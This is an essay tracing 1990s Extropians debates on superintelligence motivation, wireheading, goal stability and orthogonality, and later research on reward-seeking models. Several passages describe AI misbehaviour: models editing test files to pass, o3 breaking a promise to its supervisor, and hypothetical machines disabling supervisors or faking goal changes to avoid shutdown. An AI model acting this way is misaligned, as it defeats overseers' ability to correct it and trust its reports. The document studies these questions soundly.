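In August 1996 Voss expected an AI to have some basic pain and pleasure motivator. Five months later Bostrom (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, argued that such a motivator would fail in a superintelligence that could alter itself. He sent the message to the Extropians list on 28 January and resent it the next day because the first copy was badly formatted.

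### The autopotent system

Bostrom asked readers to consider a superintelligence with full control over its internal machinery. It might rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program. He also assumed that it understood its own architecture about as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand the brain. He called such a system "autopotent", meaning that it has complete knowledge of itself and complete power over itself. He expected superintelligences to tend to become autopotent. Self-knowledge would come easily to them, and they would get the power either because people allowed it or through their own cunning.

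Suppose people give this system a difficult physics problem and promise it pleasure if it succeeds. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, solving the problem is only an inefficient means to it. The system can switch the pleasure on directly, make it as intense as possible and leave it on indefinitely. It can also put itself into the exact state that solving the problem would have produced. Either way, it has no more reason to work on physics. This is now called wireheading, in which an agent obtains its reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be "an egoistic hedonist". Telmo Menezes made a version of the argument on the Everything List in 2016.

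Bostrom proposed giving the system an ultimate goal outside itself. A system whose goal is to solve the physics problem cannot achieve it by giving itself pleasure or a false belief that it has succeeded. The system can predict this, so it has no reason to tamper with itself in either way.

### Two agents and three options

An invented example shows how maximising reward differs from solving problems. Suppose that two agents each have an 80% chance of solving a problem if they try. Their makers have given each a reward signal that reads 10 after a success and 0 after a failure, though it can go as high as 1,000. The reward-maximiser values an outcome at whatever its signal reads. The problem-solver ignores the signal and values solving the problem at 10 and not solving it at 0.

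| Option | Value to the reward-maximiser | Value to the problem-solver |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the problem | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Turn the signal up to its maximum | 1,000 | 0 |
| Implant a false memory of success | 10 | 0 |

Only the reward-maximiser rewrites itself. Both agents value honest work at 8, so an observer could not have told them apart before they were able to rewrite themselves.

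The false memory is the subtler temptation, because the problem-solver would afterwards be certain that it had succeeded. But it must choose before the operation, while it still knows that the problem would remain unsolved. Bostrom's remedy works because the problem-solver judges each possible future by its current goal and knowledge.

The example assumes that the problem-solver has the right goal, but engineers would have to build that goal in. They cannot connect a machine directly to the truth about physics, only to evidence such as the output of a program that checks solutions. If the machine's goal is a passing result from the checker and it can tamper with the checker, tampering is worth 10 and honest work is still worth 8. The machine will cheat even if the checker is in another building, which makes the goal external in Bostrom's sense. To prevent this, the goal has to refer to the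 solution itself rather than to any sign of one, and Bostrom's post contains no method for achieving that.

The problem-solver's present goal also gives it a reason to keep that goal, just as love of people would have done for the machine that a list member proposed in August 1996. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later described keeping one's goals as a means to a wide range of final goals. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and it does not protect the agent from changes whose effects it fails to foresee.

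### Wanting to go on wanting

On 3 February, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, Hanson (1997) suggested an alternative to the external goal. The system could prefer stability in one of the areas under its control, so that it wants to do what people tell it and "wants to continue to want this". He said Minsky had pursued the idea in *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book that explains the mind as a collection of simple parts. In the same book, Minsky raised the worry that Bostrom started from, writing that if people could take control of their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything.

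Hanson's extra preference matters when a change is tempting but risky. Suppose the problem-solver values a solution at 10, and an upgrade would raise its chance of success from 80% to 95%, with a 10% risk of scrambling its goal so that it gives up on the problem. Staying the same is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the upgrade is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so it takes the upgrade. If it also places a value of 10 on continuing to want the solution, staying the same is worth 8 + 10 = 18 and the upgrade is worth 0.9 × (9.5 + 10) = 17.55, so it declines.

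The next day Bostrom accepted the suggestion and said he had meant something similar. His first post had allowed pleasure a part in the system's motivation if the system also considered it bad to tamper with its own motivation centre. He had called this an external value, which he now admitted was misleading, and he sorted goals into four categories instead:

- internal states, such as pleasure or believing a theorem;
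- internal sequences, such as believing a theorem as a result of having checked it;
- external states, such as complexity in the world;
- external sequences, such as complexity that natural evolution has created without human intervention.

This improves on the simple contrast between internal and external goals. A machine whose goal is to believe a theorem can implant the belief. But if its goal is to believe the theorem as a result of checking it, an implanted belief would have the wrong history, so the machine still has to do the checking even though its goal is about its own mind.

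A dislike of tampering will not restrain the machine if the dislike is only an unpleasant feeling. An autopotent system that cares only about how it feels can remove that feeling in the same operation that turns on the pleasure, so at least one of its values must be about something other than pleasure. Hanson's version meets this condition, but if the makers discover a mistake and order the machine to accept a new goal, its desire to obey conflicts with its desire to keep its current goals. The desire that keeps its goals stable also protects any errors in them, as with the machine that would love people in a slightly mistaken way.

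Bostrom reprinted most of the post nearly word for word in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), an essay dated 9 April and revised until September 1998. The revised essay replaces the post's external value with "the internal value of stability", which forbids the system to change its control and evaluation mechanisms. Bostrom does not credit Hanson at that point. The idea was partly in Bostrom's first post, but "stability" was Hanson's word and Hanson's reply had prompted the correction to "internal", so this is a fairly clear case of a list discussion changing a published text.

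In this essay Bostrom added the assumption that the system, before going straight for the pleasure, was convinced that its human supervisors would not interfere. He did not develop the point, but it makes the pleasure machine look dangerous as well as useless. If its supervisors have a 1% chance of resetting it on any given day, its pleasure will last 100 days on average. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000 days. A machine whose only goal is pleasure therefore has a strong reason to first make sure its supervisors cannot interfere, or to keep working on the physics problem until they stop watching.

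### Choosing what to desire

Bostrom was suspicious of a popular idea that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual and spiritual pursuits regardless of their practical use. A mind that can attach pleasure to any activity, he reasoned, might as well attach it to one that also serves a practical purpose. It would cherish spiritual values if somebody built it to, but people should not assume that the laws of human psychology apply to it. This also counts against Forste's hope of the previous September, which rested on the varied interests of the brightest humans, because humans cannot choose what they enjoy as such a mind could.

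Bostrom then turned to human desires. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and a wish to be free of the craving is a second-order desire, because it is about another desire. At present, people often give in to the craving despite that wish. Bostrom argued that sufficiently powerful drugs or other technologies for changing desires would let people's second-order desires determine their first-order ones. Since technology also gives desires more effect on the world, he thought that what would matter most for predicting the long-term future were the fundamental physical constraints and the higher-order desires of whichever agents had the most power when it became possible to choose first-order desires.

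If this is right, the distribution of power at that moment could matter for a very long time. In the essay, Bostrom told a "somewhat ludicrous" story in which one of two religions, each about equally likely to arise, uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts until it dominates. He was too hopeful that higher-order desires, or wishes about what to want, would make prediction easier. Many people have vague or conflicting wishes of this kind, and anyone who can edit a craving can probably also edit the wish to be rid of it. Bostrom did not explain why people would always edit their lower desires to suit their higher ones.

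Max M Rasmussen replied on 29 January that ordinary human motives were the most dangerous thing about the technologies the list admired. A single madman with the recipe for "gray goo", runaway self-replicating nanomachines, could destroy the world, so somebody needed to change the goals of dangerous minorities. Sandberg answered that changing their goals was probably much harder than building nanotechnology or AI. He argued that the expected number of disasters would rise, because destructive devices were becoming more powerful and cheaper and the proportion of madmen would never fall to zero. He found faults in halting technology, preventing nasty inventions, monitoring everybody and building an automated immune system against nanomachines, and concluded that the only stable protection was probably dispersion. Neither man disputed the argument about autopotence.

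The power to choose one's own desires came up again in July 1998, when Hanson suggested in another thread that intelligence changes a mind's tactics much more than its primary purposes. An unsigned reply, probably from Clemmensen, objected that a superintelligence controls its own motivations and might well not keep the old ones. The writer explained that "choose to" here meant "be motivated to". This weakens the objection, because a superintelligence deciding whether to keep its old goals must at first be motivated by those goals.

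### Reward-seeking in trained models

Bostrom's argument applies to a system whose ultimate goal is to experience reward. Researchers can now investigate the separate question of whether rewarding a machine gives it that goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can improve without representing the score, and it can pick up tendencies that don't affect the score. In a simulation for *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on reward spread when it tended to accompany quality and declined when it tended to accompany the lack of it.

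Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else, and it does not require any feeling of pleasure. As with the two agents in the table, ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader and the developers agree.

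The team therefore gave models false beliefs about which coding styles the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the two preferred opposite styles. The team trained one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

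The documents had to describe both parties. In early trials, they described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, while its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded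 honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so they did not teach it to lie, but it mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks, the same trick as tampering with the checker in the example above. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. Learning to cheat on particular tests seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

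This is good evidence that training can produce something like the reward-maximiser, though the tasks were mostly short and the rise during training comes from a single run. None of these models was autopotent, so the study cannot show what a reward-seeker would do with full control of itself. But on 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, without finding the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the documents or the training recipe needed more work.

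In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) describes a toy experiment that comes closer to self-reward. A small model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, and each score served as the reward for that answer. The 60 runs produced very different behavior, from claims of humanlike feelings to Party loyalism and hyphenated word salad. In at least one run, the model learned to say in its answers that they deserved full marks. The experiment is a poor test of Bostrom's prediction because the model was not directly rewarded for giving itself higher scores, but it shows how erratic training can become when no outside standard determines the reward.

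It is less clear why some models become reward-seekers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

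A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and a habit's weight grows by 1% each time it is rewarded. A trick that works on one kind of task is rewarded 10 times, so its weight grows by a factor of about 1.1. Working out what the grader rewards is rewarded 1,000 times and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it can overtake a trick that was initially thousands of times more common. If there were only one kind of task, both habits would be rewarded 1,000 times and the trick would keep its lead.

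Doing what the developers intend also works on every task, as long as the grader scores correctly. But if the grader wrongly rewards something else in 5% of the steps, this strategy is rewarded in only 950 of 1,000 steps, and reward-seeking gains on it by a factor of about 1.6.

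## Whether a superintelligence would find its own morality: 1996 to 1999

Voss, Hanson and Bostrom had looked for a machine's good behaviour in its design, its circumstances or its rewards. Yudkowsky, who was 17 in December 1996, argued on the Extropians list over the next two years or so that a mind that reasoned well enough would work out what was right and do it. If he was correct, specifying a machine's values would be unnecessary and might even do harm, because the makers' moral mistakes would get in the way of the machine's better judgement.

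### Trusting a machine that argues well

In the thread *Goal-based AI*, the programmer Lee Daniel Crocker argued that anyone building an AI able to harm humans should first hard-wire it not to. Yudkowsky asked how, pointing out that human emotions are evolution's attempt at hard-wiring and that people still override them, as celibates do. Crocker (1996) replied on 30 December that evolution was stupid and had merely had a head start of four billion years. He also proposed letting the machine deduce any goal, even that it should kill him, while its hardware prevented it from acting until it had convinced him to trust it.

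Yudkowsky replied the next morning that if any words could persuade a human to release a Power, the Power would know those words. He added that people would probably be less likely to release a friendly Power than an evil one, because the evil one could lie. Crocker held that a robot that convinces people of its safety "with valid reason" is safe, and that people who let it play on their emotions deserve what they get. He conceded that a malevolent machine might well fool a scientist who was not critical enough, but thought its makers could perhaps also hard-wire it not to lie.

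Yudkowsky trusted human reason less. He wrote that a malevolent Power would model its judge and test statements on a billion simulated copies until it found the ones that worked. He concluded that Crocker's procedure would free the malevolent minds and lock up "the only beings capable of saving us".

Suppose that 50 of 100 machines are friendly and 50 are malevolent, and that the judge releases 30% of the friendly ones and 90% of the malevolent ones. The judge then releases 15 friendly machines and 45 malevolent ones, so three-quarters of the released machines are malevolent. Tossing a coin would have been better. These figures are invented, and they assume that friendly machines are too scrupulous to manipulate anyone. A friendly Power might use the same tricks if it believed that many lives depended on its release. The judge's verdict would then no longer favour malevolent machines, but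 it would carry no information about which machines were friendly, so it would still give no reason to release one.

Crocker also overlooks the difference between a valid argument and a true conclusion. Valid reasoning leads to a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and the key premise here is what the machine wants, which the judge knows mainly from the machine. Crocker could have asked for something stronger, a proof about the machine's program that a separate, simpler program could check. The machine could not sway that checker with flattery, but somebody would still have to define "safe" for it, which brings back the problem of specifying values.

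Yudkowsky advised programming the machines properly, giving them "ethics instead of emotion" and letting them loose. Forste objected that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion. Yudkowsky replied that he had already explained at length, in several posts and on a web page, how a "self-justifying goal system" differs from evolved priorities, and he declined to repeat the explanation. Forste's objection still identified the weak point, because letting the machines loose is safe only if reasoning can supply the ethics, and in 1996 Yudkowsky mostly assumed that it could.

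### Objective morality as a safeguard

Yudkowsky (1998) had to defend this view on 2 December 1998, in an Extropians thread titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". He told fellow member Paul Hughes that he distrusted the goals humans are born with. He argued that these goals had evolved among hunter-gatherers because they helped genes to spread, and that a person who put survival first was only embracing "genetic puppet strings". He suspected that the goals people reach by reasoning correspond to something real, much as what people see usually corresponds to physical objects, and that choosing a wrong goal would be like hallucinating.

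*Ethics and Morality*, a post from October 1997, contains the best analogy for this view. Nobody can picture a square with an area of −1, and evolution gave humans no feeling for the complex numbers that such a square would require, but physics needs them anyway. The post argues that right and wrong are also facts that hold regardless of what humans think.

Yudkowsky's practical argument was that since nobody knows what objective morality requires, people should create a mind able to find out, and do it quickly, before they destroy themselves with nanotechnology or nuclear weapons. On 4 December Bostrom denied the premise. He wrote that everybody on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could easily agree on many other such truths. One might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity, the arrival of minds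 greater than ours. If so, and if waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, the right thing to do would be to wait.

Yudkowsky replied that this was no reason to wait. He argued that if saving the people now alive really was the moral thing to do, superintelligences would be "bound by the same reasoning" and would save them. If the reasoning was mistaken, they would not be bound by it, and humans would have been wrong to insist on it. He allowed that it would be a real problem if morality did not bind superintelligences at all, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

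This argument offers a way around the members' problem in 1996, when they could not agree on which purposes to share with a machine. It also deals with errors that the makers do not know they are making. Yudkowsky rewrote one of Bostrom's paragraphs, swapping the words for morality and reality and moving the date back 500 years, so that it defended the flat Earth. A code of conduct from that period would look as bad to us as its geography does. A machine devoted to such a code would enforce it for ever, whereas one that looked for the right answer could abandon it.

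The safeguard works only if moral facts exist, a superintelligence can discover them, and the discovery changes what it does. Finney asked how anyone could single out the absolute morality from the infinitely many programs that rank actions. Yudkowsky wrote that the only honest answer to whether an absolute morality existed was "I don't know". He also could not explain why one description of the world is real and the others are not, and he hoped that a superintelligence would understand both problems.

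Bostrom questioned whether a mind that knows what is good will also do it. In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in full on 6 December, Bostrom observed that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he could not see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He thought a clever enough mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but that how much weight it gives them when it plans depends on how altruistic it is. He concluded that the makers should build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

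The example of wicked humans is not conclusive, because a realist can say that they were not clever enough or that their passions overcame them. But it meant that Yudkowsky had to explain why a machine would find moral truth irresistible once it recognized it, when people resist it so easily. His posts in the thread offer only the hope that it would.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not solve the control problem. It shows at most that whatever happens to people will be right, and Yudkowsky did not claim that objective morality would favour humans. In a post that Hughes quoted on 6 December, Yudkowsky said he had never proposed to exterminate anybody, but accepted that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would defer to a superintelligence on the question even if he knew that everyone would die as a result.

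### Bostrom's proposal of December 1998

Yudkowsky called building in particular values "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". He warned that if the definition were too rigid, a machine might forbid people to copy their minds into computers, or even to relieve their boredom, for an unimaginable number of years. He expected errors in the first statement of the values either to cancel out, so that the AI would reach the correct answers anyway, or to build up with unpredictable results. He gave coercing an AI a 1% chance of bringing paradise rather than extermination. He thought the plan might also require lasting constraints on human minds, which would make success another hundred times less likely.

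He gave no basis for the figures. His two cases also leave out errors that stay the same size, as they would in a machine that protects its goals along with any flaws in them. Some of those flaws would be tolerable, and others would be as bad as the one he described.

Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words like "good" and how they intend them to apply. Its makers would still have to define a moral system that valued human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans, and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He agreed that getting this wrong might end humanity. To reduce the risk, the makers could add a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule the machine's other rules by democratic decision.

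The clause is an improvement, since it lets people correct a mistake after the machine is running, and it answers the boredom example. But the persuasive machine that Bostrom had imagined in 1996 could win any vote, so the clause protects people only if the machine's other values keep it from manipulating the voters. Somebody must also decide who counts as a human descendant. If copied minds can vote, whoever controls the copying can make enough voters to decide the result.

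Yudkowsky had also said that it would be immoral to ensure that the machines would be kind to humans. Bostrom replied that people should do it anyway, because they want to survive, and that there were enough resources in the universe to be generous. He called it a moral insurance policy, in case human life turned out to have great moral value. This is a good reply to someone who says they don't know what is right, because not knowing is no reason to risk human extinction, which nobody could undo.

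Other members accepted parts of each case. Brown (1998), posting the same day, agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose durable constraints on such a complex self-modifying system, and asked why anybody should build one. Clemmensen applied his 1996 argument about intermediate goals to a machine whose programmers had told it that painting things red was good. The machine would want more intelligence to help it paint, so it could grow cleverer without changing its goal. But he also asked why no researcher would ever build a machine that could modify its goals. A week later Hanson (1998) doubted that anyone could know such things yet. Many existing programs had conflicting goals and an executive module to settle the conflicts, and he thought those designs might win out.

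### Whether a machine would keep the goals it was given

Bostrom hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence. The paper does not seem to have appeared, but the argument resumed in February 1999 over additions to a transhumanist FAQ. The draft suggested building an inviolable moral code into the core of posthumans' programming. Brown objected that this was mind control, and that such a code could not restrain a society of self-modifying superintelligences forever. In 1996, Sandberg had raised a similar doubt about preassigned goals.

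Bostrom replied on 23 February that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, so it would not look for a way around it. He argued that people do not try to abolish their survival instinct just because they know it evolved. The next day he added that the machine could be free to think about morality and even to rewrite its values. He saw the makers as choosing one kind of value over another, not as coercing the machine. Brown decided that the word "inviolable" had caused the problem and proposed saying that the machines should understand and respect human moral codes. Bostrom answered, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." He had drawn the same distinction in December, between recognising the good and being moved by it.

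On 3 March Bostrom illustrated what he meant by a fundamental value with RatioBot, a robot in a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen. RatioBot has a long list that assigns a number to every possible state of that world, and a module that simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead. It carries out the sequence leading to the state with the highest number. A cleverer version, RatioBotII, has another module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals, which change with the situation. The robot's fundamental values are the numbers on the list, which do not change.

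If RatioBot can reach a state worth 8 within ten moves, and a state worth 20 is fourteen moves away, it settles for 8. RatioBotII heads for 20, perhaps through a state worth only 2. It is more intelligent and behaves quite differently, but it has the same values. If it could edit its list of values, it would leave the list alone. Raising the 8 to 100 would make its later self stop at that state, which is still worth only 8 by the list it has when it decides whether to make the change. Brown predicted that a superintelligence would amend its values and improve its goal system. Bostrom asked by what standard it would do so, and RatioBotII shows why that was a good question.

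On 25 February Yudkowsky rejected this whole picture, arguing that goals are an artefact of how human minds happen to work. He held that any system that can reason about its own reasoning can make choices based on what it knows, and that those choices will change as it learns more, if only "in the third decimal place". He concluded that superintelligences probably have no goal systems and that an absolutely constant goal system was impossible.

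Yudkowsky had sketched the mechanism the day before. A machine would start with no goals and consider two possibilities: either some goal has a nonzero value, or every goal has a value of zero. In the second case all choices are equally good, so that possibility doesn't affect any decision. The machine can therefore act as if some goal is worth pursuing, and it has a reason to think about what that goal might be. He called goals that arise this way "Interim" and goals that programmers impose "Arbitrary". Programmers have to guard an Arbitrary goal with special code, but they can protect an Interim goal by explaining to the machine why it makes sense.

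The derivation depends on an unstated goal. A machine that ranks its choices by expected value already aims at whatever has value, and one that doesn't could accept that some goal is worth pursuing and still not pursue it. The derivation also doesn't establish which goal is worth pursuing. For every goal that might have positive value, the opposite goal might have it instead, and a blank machine has no grounds for preferring either.

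On 27 February Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals. It does not need emotions, because a cold but shrewd military commander could do his job without any, as long as he knew what outcome he was trying to achieve. This refutes the claim that superintelligences would have no goals, at least if they act, but it does not show that their goals would be permanent. A commander who always acts with a purpose can still change that purpose from year to year.

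Yudkowsky pressed that point on 28 February, writing that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had moved from eating and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that values can change without anyone rationally choosing the change, as they do at puberty. He thought the values people profess are often more like official policies, since few people would suffer torment and death for them. He also argued that when two supposedly fundamental values conflict, people have to weigh one against the other, which shows that neither was fundamental. As for "do what is right", he thought it came close to meaning "do the best thing to do", and so had no content.

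Yudkowsky pointed out that it did mean something, because he would stop working towards a Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. He then asked why the conflicts Bostrom found in people would not occur in an AI. Bostrom admitted that they could occur in an AI of roughly human level, unless its values were very clear and unambiguous. On 24 February he had been tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change. This risked making it true by definition that fundamental values last, while leaving open whether any given machine has one.

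RatioBot's list covers every state of a finite world. No list of human values could do that, so a machine with humanlike values would keep meeting situations its makers had not assigned a number. Brown had given an example of what might follow, in which an AI starts with a rule against harming humans, extends it to all sentient life and then to all living things, decides that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person, and blows up a McDonald's to prevent murder. Bostrom thought the makers could easily avoid this by giving the machine a desire to interpret its values as they had intended. That would be progress, but they would still have to get that one desire exactly right.

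In his last reply to the example, on 3 March, Yudkowsky said that human purposes are propositions, which people believe to some degree and drop when the justification fails. Bostrom had just listed his own values, and Yudkowsky asked whether he would change his mind if a Power announced that all Powers shared them except for the word "blissful". Bostrom said he did not understand what it would mean for values to be true, but that he might conclude he had misdescribed what he wanted.

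This answer is sensible, but it weakens the reassurance Bostrom had offered. If he can correct the description of his values on a smarter mind's advice, a machine can correct the description of its own. It may one day discover that "respect for human rights" never accurately described what it valued. Philosophically, this differs from a change of values, but the effect on the people whose rights were at stake would be the same.

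By then the two men had come close to agreeing on what to do. On 24 February Yudkowsky had quoted an offer from Bostrom to let superintelligences think without restriction if they started with respect for human rights as a default. If there was an objective morality, they would discover it and change their values, so the default would do no harm. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, although he worried that conflicts between the default and a superintelligence's own conclusions might drive it insane.

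### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described how his view changed in a series of essays in September 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he traced the original mistake to his teens. He had used his intelligence to build his own ethics, so when people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that a chimpanzee could not understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that superintelligence would surely mean "supermorality".

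*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out the argument Yudkowsky had reached by 1997 and later gave Bostrom in symbols. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which action to choose. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning and build a superintelligence to find it. In the essay, he recognized that he had treated "should" as a force that compels any mind that grasps it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right". He warned readers not to trust his memory of the details, but the archive supports his account. In 1998 he claimed that sound moral reasoning would bind superintelligences and that unsound reasoning would not, which rests on the same assumption.

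Yudkowsky's view began to change in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when he considered that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his own theory, that preference did not count. But people who held it would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he could not bear the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably preferred not to be killed. So he started to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic.

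An invented calculation shows how much this small amendment changes. Suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of discovering true morality and acting on it, an outcome worth 100. In the other 90% of cases, nothing matters objectively and the machine kills everyone. The 1997 argument counts those cases as zero, so building the machine is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If people's wish to live also counts, and their deaths are worth −50, the total is 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. With a fallback that makes the machine spare people whenever it cannot derive other instructions from logic, the total is 10 again.

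The fallback closely resembles the default values that Bostrom had offered in February 1999 and that Yudkowsky had said he could accept. In the essay, Yudkowsky does not mention Bostrom and presents the idea as something that occurred to him. He may well have reached it by himself a year later, but it cannot count as an independent discovery because he had already read the same structure in a message he answered point by point.

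He gave up the old view gradually. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, published on 24 September 2008, describes how treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat, from which he could reconsider the rest. In 2001 he had still not admitted to any important mistake. He credited the change to working out the details of the plan, which forced him for the first time to think technically about putting a morality into a machine. The first result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*. Two years earlier, he had told Bostrom that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems.

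### The orthogonality thesis today

Bostrom's side of the argument later became known as the orthogonality thesis. As he stated it in 2012, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The simplest argument for this is already present in RatioBot, whose list of values is separate from its planning modules, so an engineer could keep the planner and replace the list with any other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the argument a more personal form, in which a powerful machine that cares only about paperclips is about to turn you into some but lets you argue. You could point out a mistake in its arithmetic if it had made one, but nothing you said would matter to it unless sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

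Some moral realists reply that this machine is not generally intelligent. A mind that can reason about every other subject, including unfamiliar ones, should be able to reason about ethics, and would realise that suffering is bad. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, they argue, yet humans used the general reasoning it gave them to work out moral truths. This is the best case for Yudkowsky's old position, and it makes the discovery of moral facts more plausible than he did. But it does not answer Bostrom's 1998 objection about motivation. Evolution also gave people sympathy and a need for one another's approval, so the human example cannot show what reasoning would do without them.

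Recent models offer a little evidence. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, more training made OpenAI's o3 better at its tasks and more responsive to its grader, but there was no sign that it developed a conscience of its own. A moral realist can fairly object that o3 is far from superintelligent.

Miller and colleagues object to part of the thesis for a different reason. They accept a weak version, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment. They reject a strong version, on which it is possible in every environment, because a machine may have good reason to change its goal when others can see what the goal is. In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom had allowed one exception, the "mind-scan" situation, to his rule that nobody rationally changes a fundamental value. He was probably thinking of something similar.

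Suppose that a machine's only goal is to make paperclips and that its programmers will switch it off with a probability of 60%. If it survives, it will make 1,000 paperclips, so keeping its goal gives an expected 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' wishes, it will make only 500, but the risk of a shutdown falls to 10%, so the expected number is 0.9 × 500 = 450. It therefore changes its goal because it expects to make more paperclips that way. Pretending to change would give 1,000 if it worked, but with only a 30% chance of fooling the programmers, the expected number is 300, which is fewer than if it really changed.

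The example refines Bostrom's February 1999 argument more than it refutes it, because the machine still judges the change by its old goal. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because the machine's intelligence affects which goals it ends up with. Miller and colleagues expect many machines to converge on nearly the same goals in an environment full of evenly matched rivals. But those goals would be the ones best suited to bargaining and survival, and the machines would have no reason to include human welfare unless somebody with power over them cared about it. A machine with no equals would not be under this pressure to converge, and Miller and colleagues say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of such machines.

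Yudkowsky's other claim of 1999, that goals are a human artefact, also has a modern defence in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which argues that people expect intelligent systems to pursue their own goals and preserve themselves because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will build. If a capable system can do its work without any lasting aim, the thesis is also less alarming. But a system working on a task has to be trying to achieve something, as Bostrom said of the commander, and if it has no aim of its own, the aim comes from whoever gave it the task.

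## Whether a greater mind can be predicted: the Extropians debate of September 1998

The arguments over built-in values assumed that people could say something useful about how a far greater mind would behave. Many transhumanists doubted this. Vinge had written that humans would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand humans, and members of the Extropians list made a similar comparison with insects. On 7 September 1998 Finney challenged the insect comparison, reposting an article he had first sent in July. If posthumans, the minds that might succeed ours, are to us as we are to insects, nobody can usefully analyse their behaviour. Nobody can plan to control them either, because any such plan includes a prediction of how they will respond.

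Finney's post was part of a discussion Hanson organised. According to Hanson's introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Good and Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to all 13, and for two weeks anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Hanson (1998) opened the exchange with *Singularity discussion has begun*, which asked people to concentrate on a few central issues and to offer evidence instead of just declaring their beliefs. He later put fifteen of the posts on his website. Most of them are about whether humans could understand a superintelligence or how quickly one could improve itself.

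### What an insect knows about people

Finney pointed out that insects may not understand anything at all, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He asked whether an insect's model of the world still works when the insect meets a human. A butterfly's model does, because it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived around people. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts, and suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

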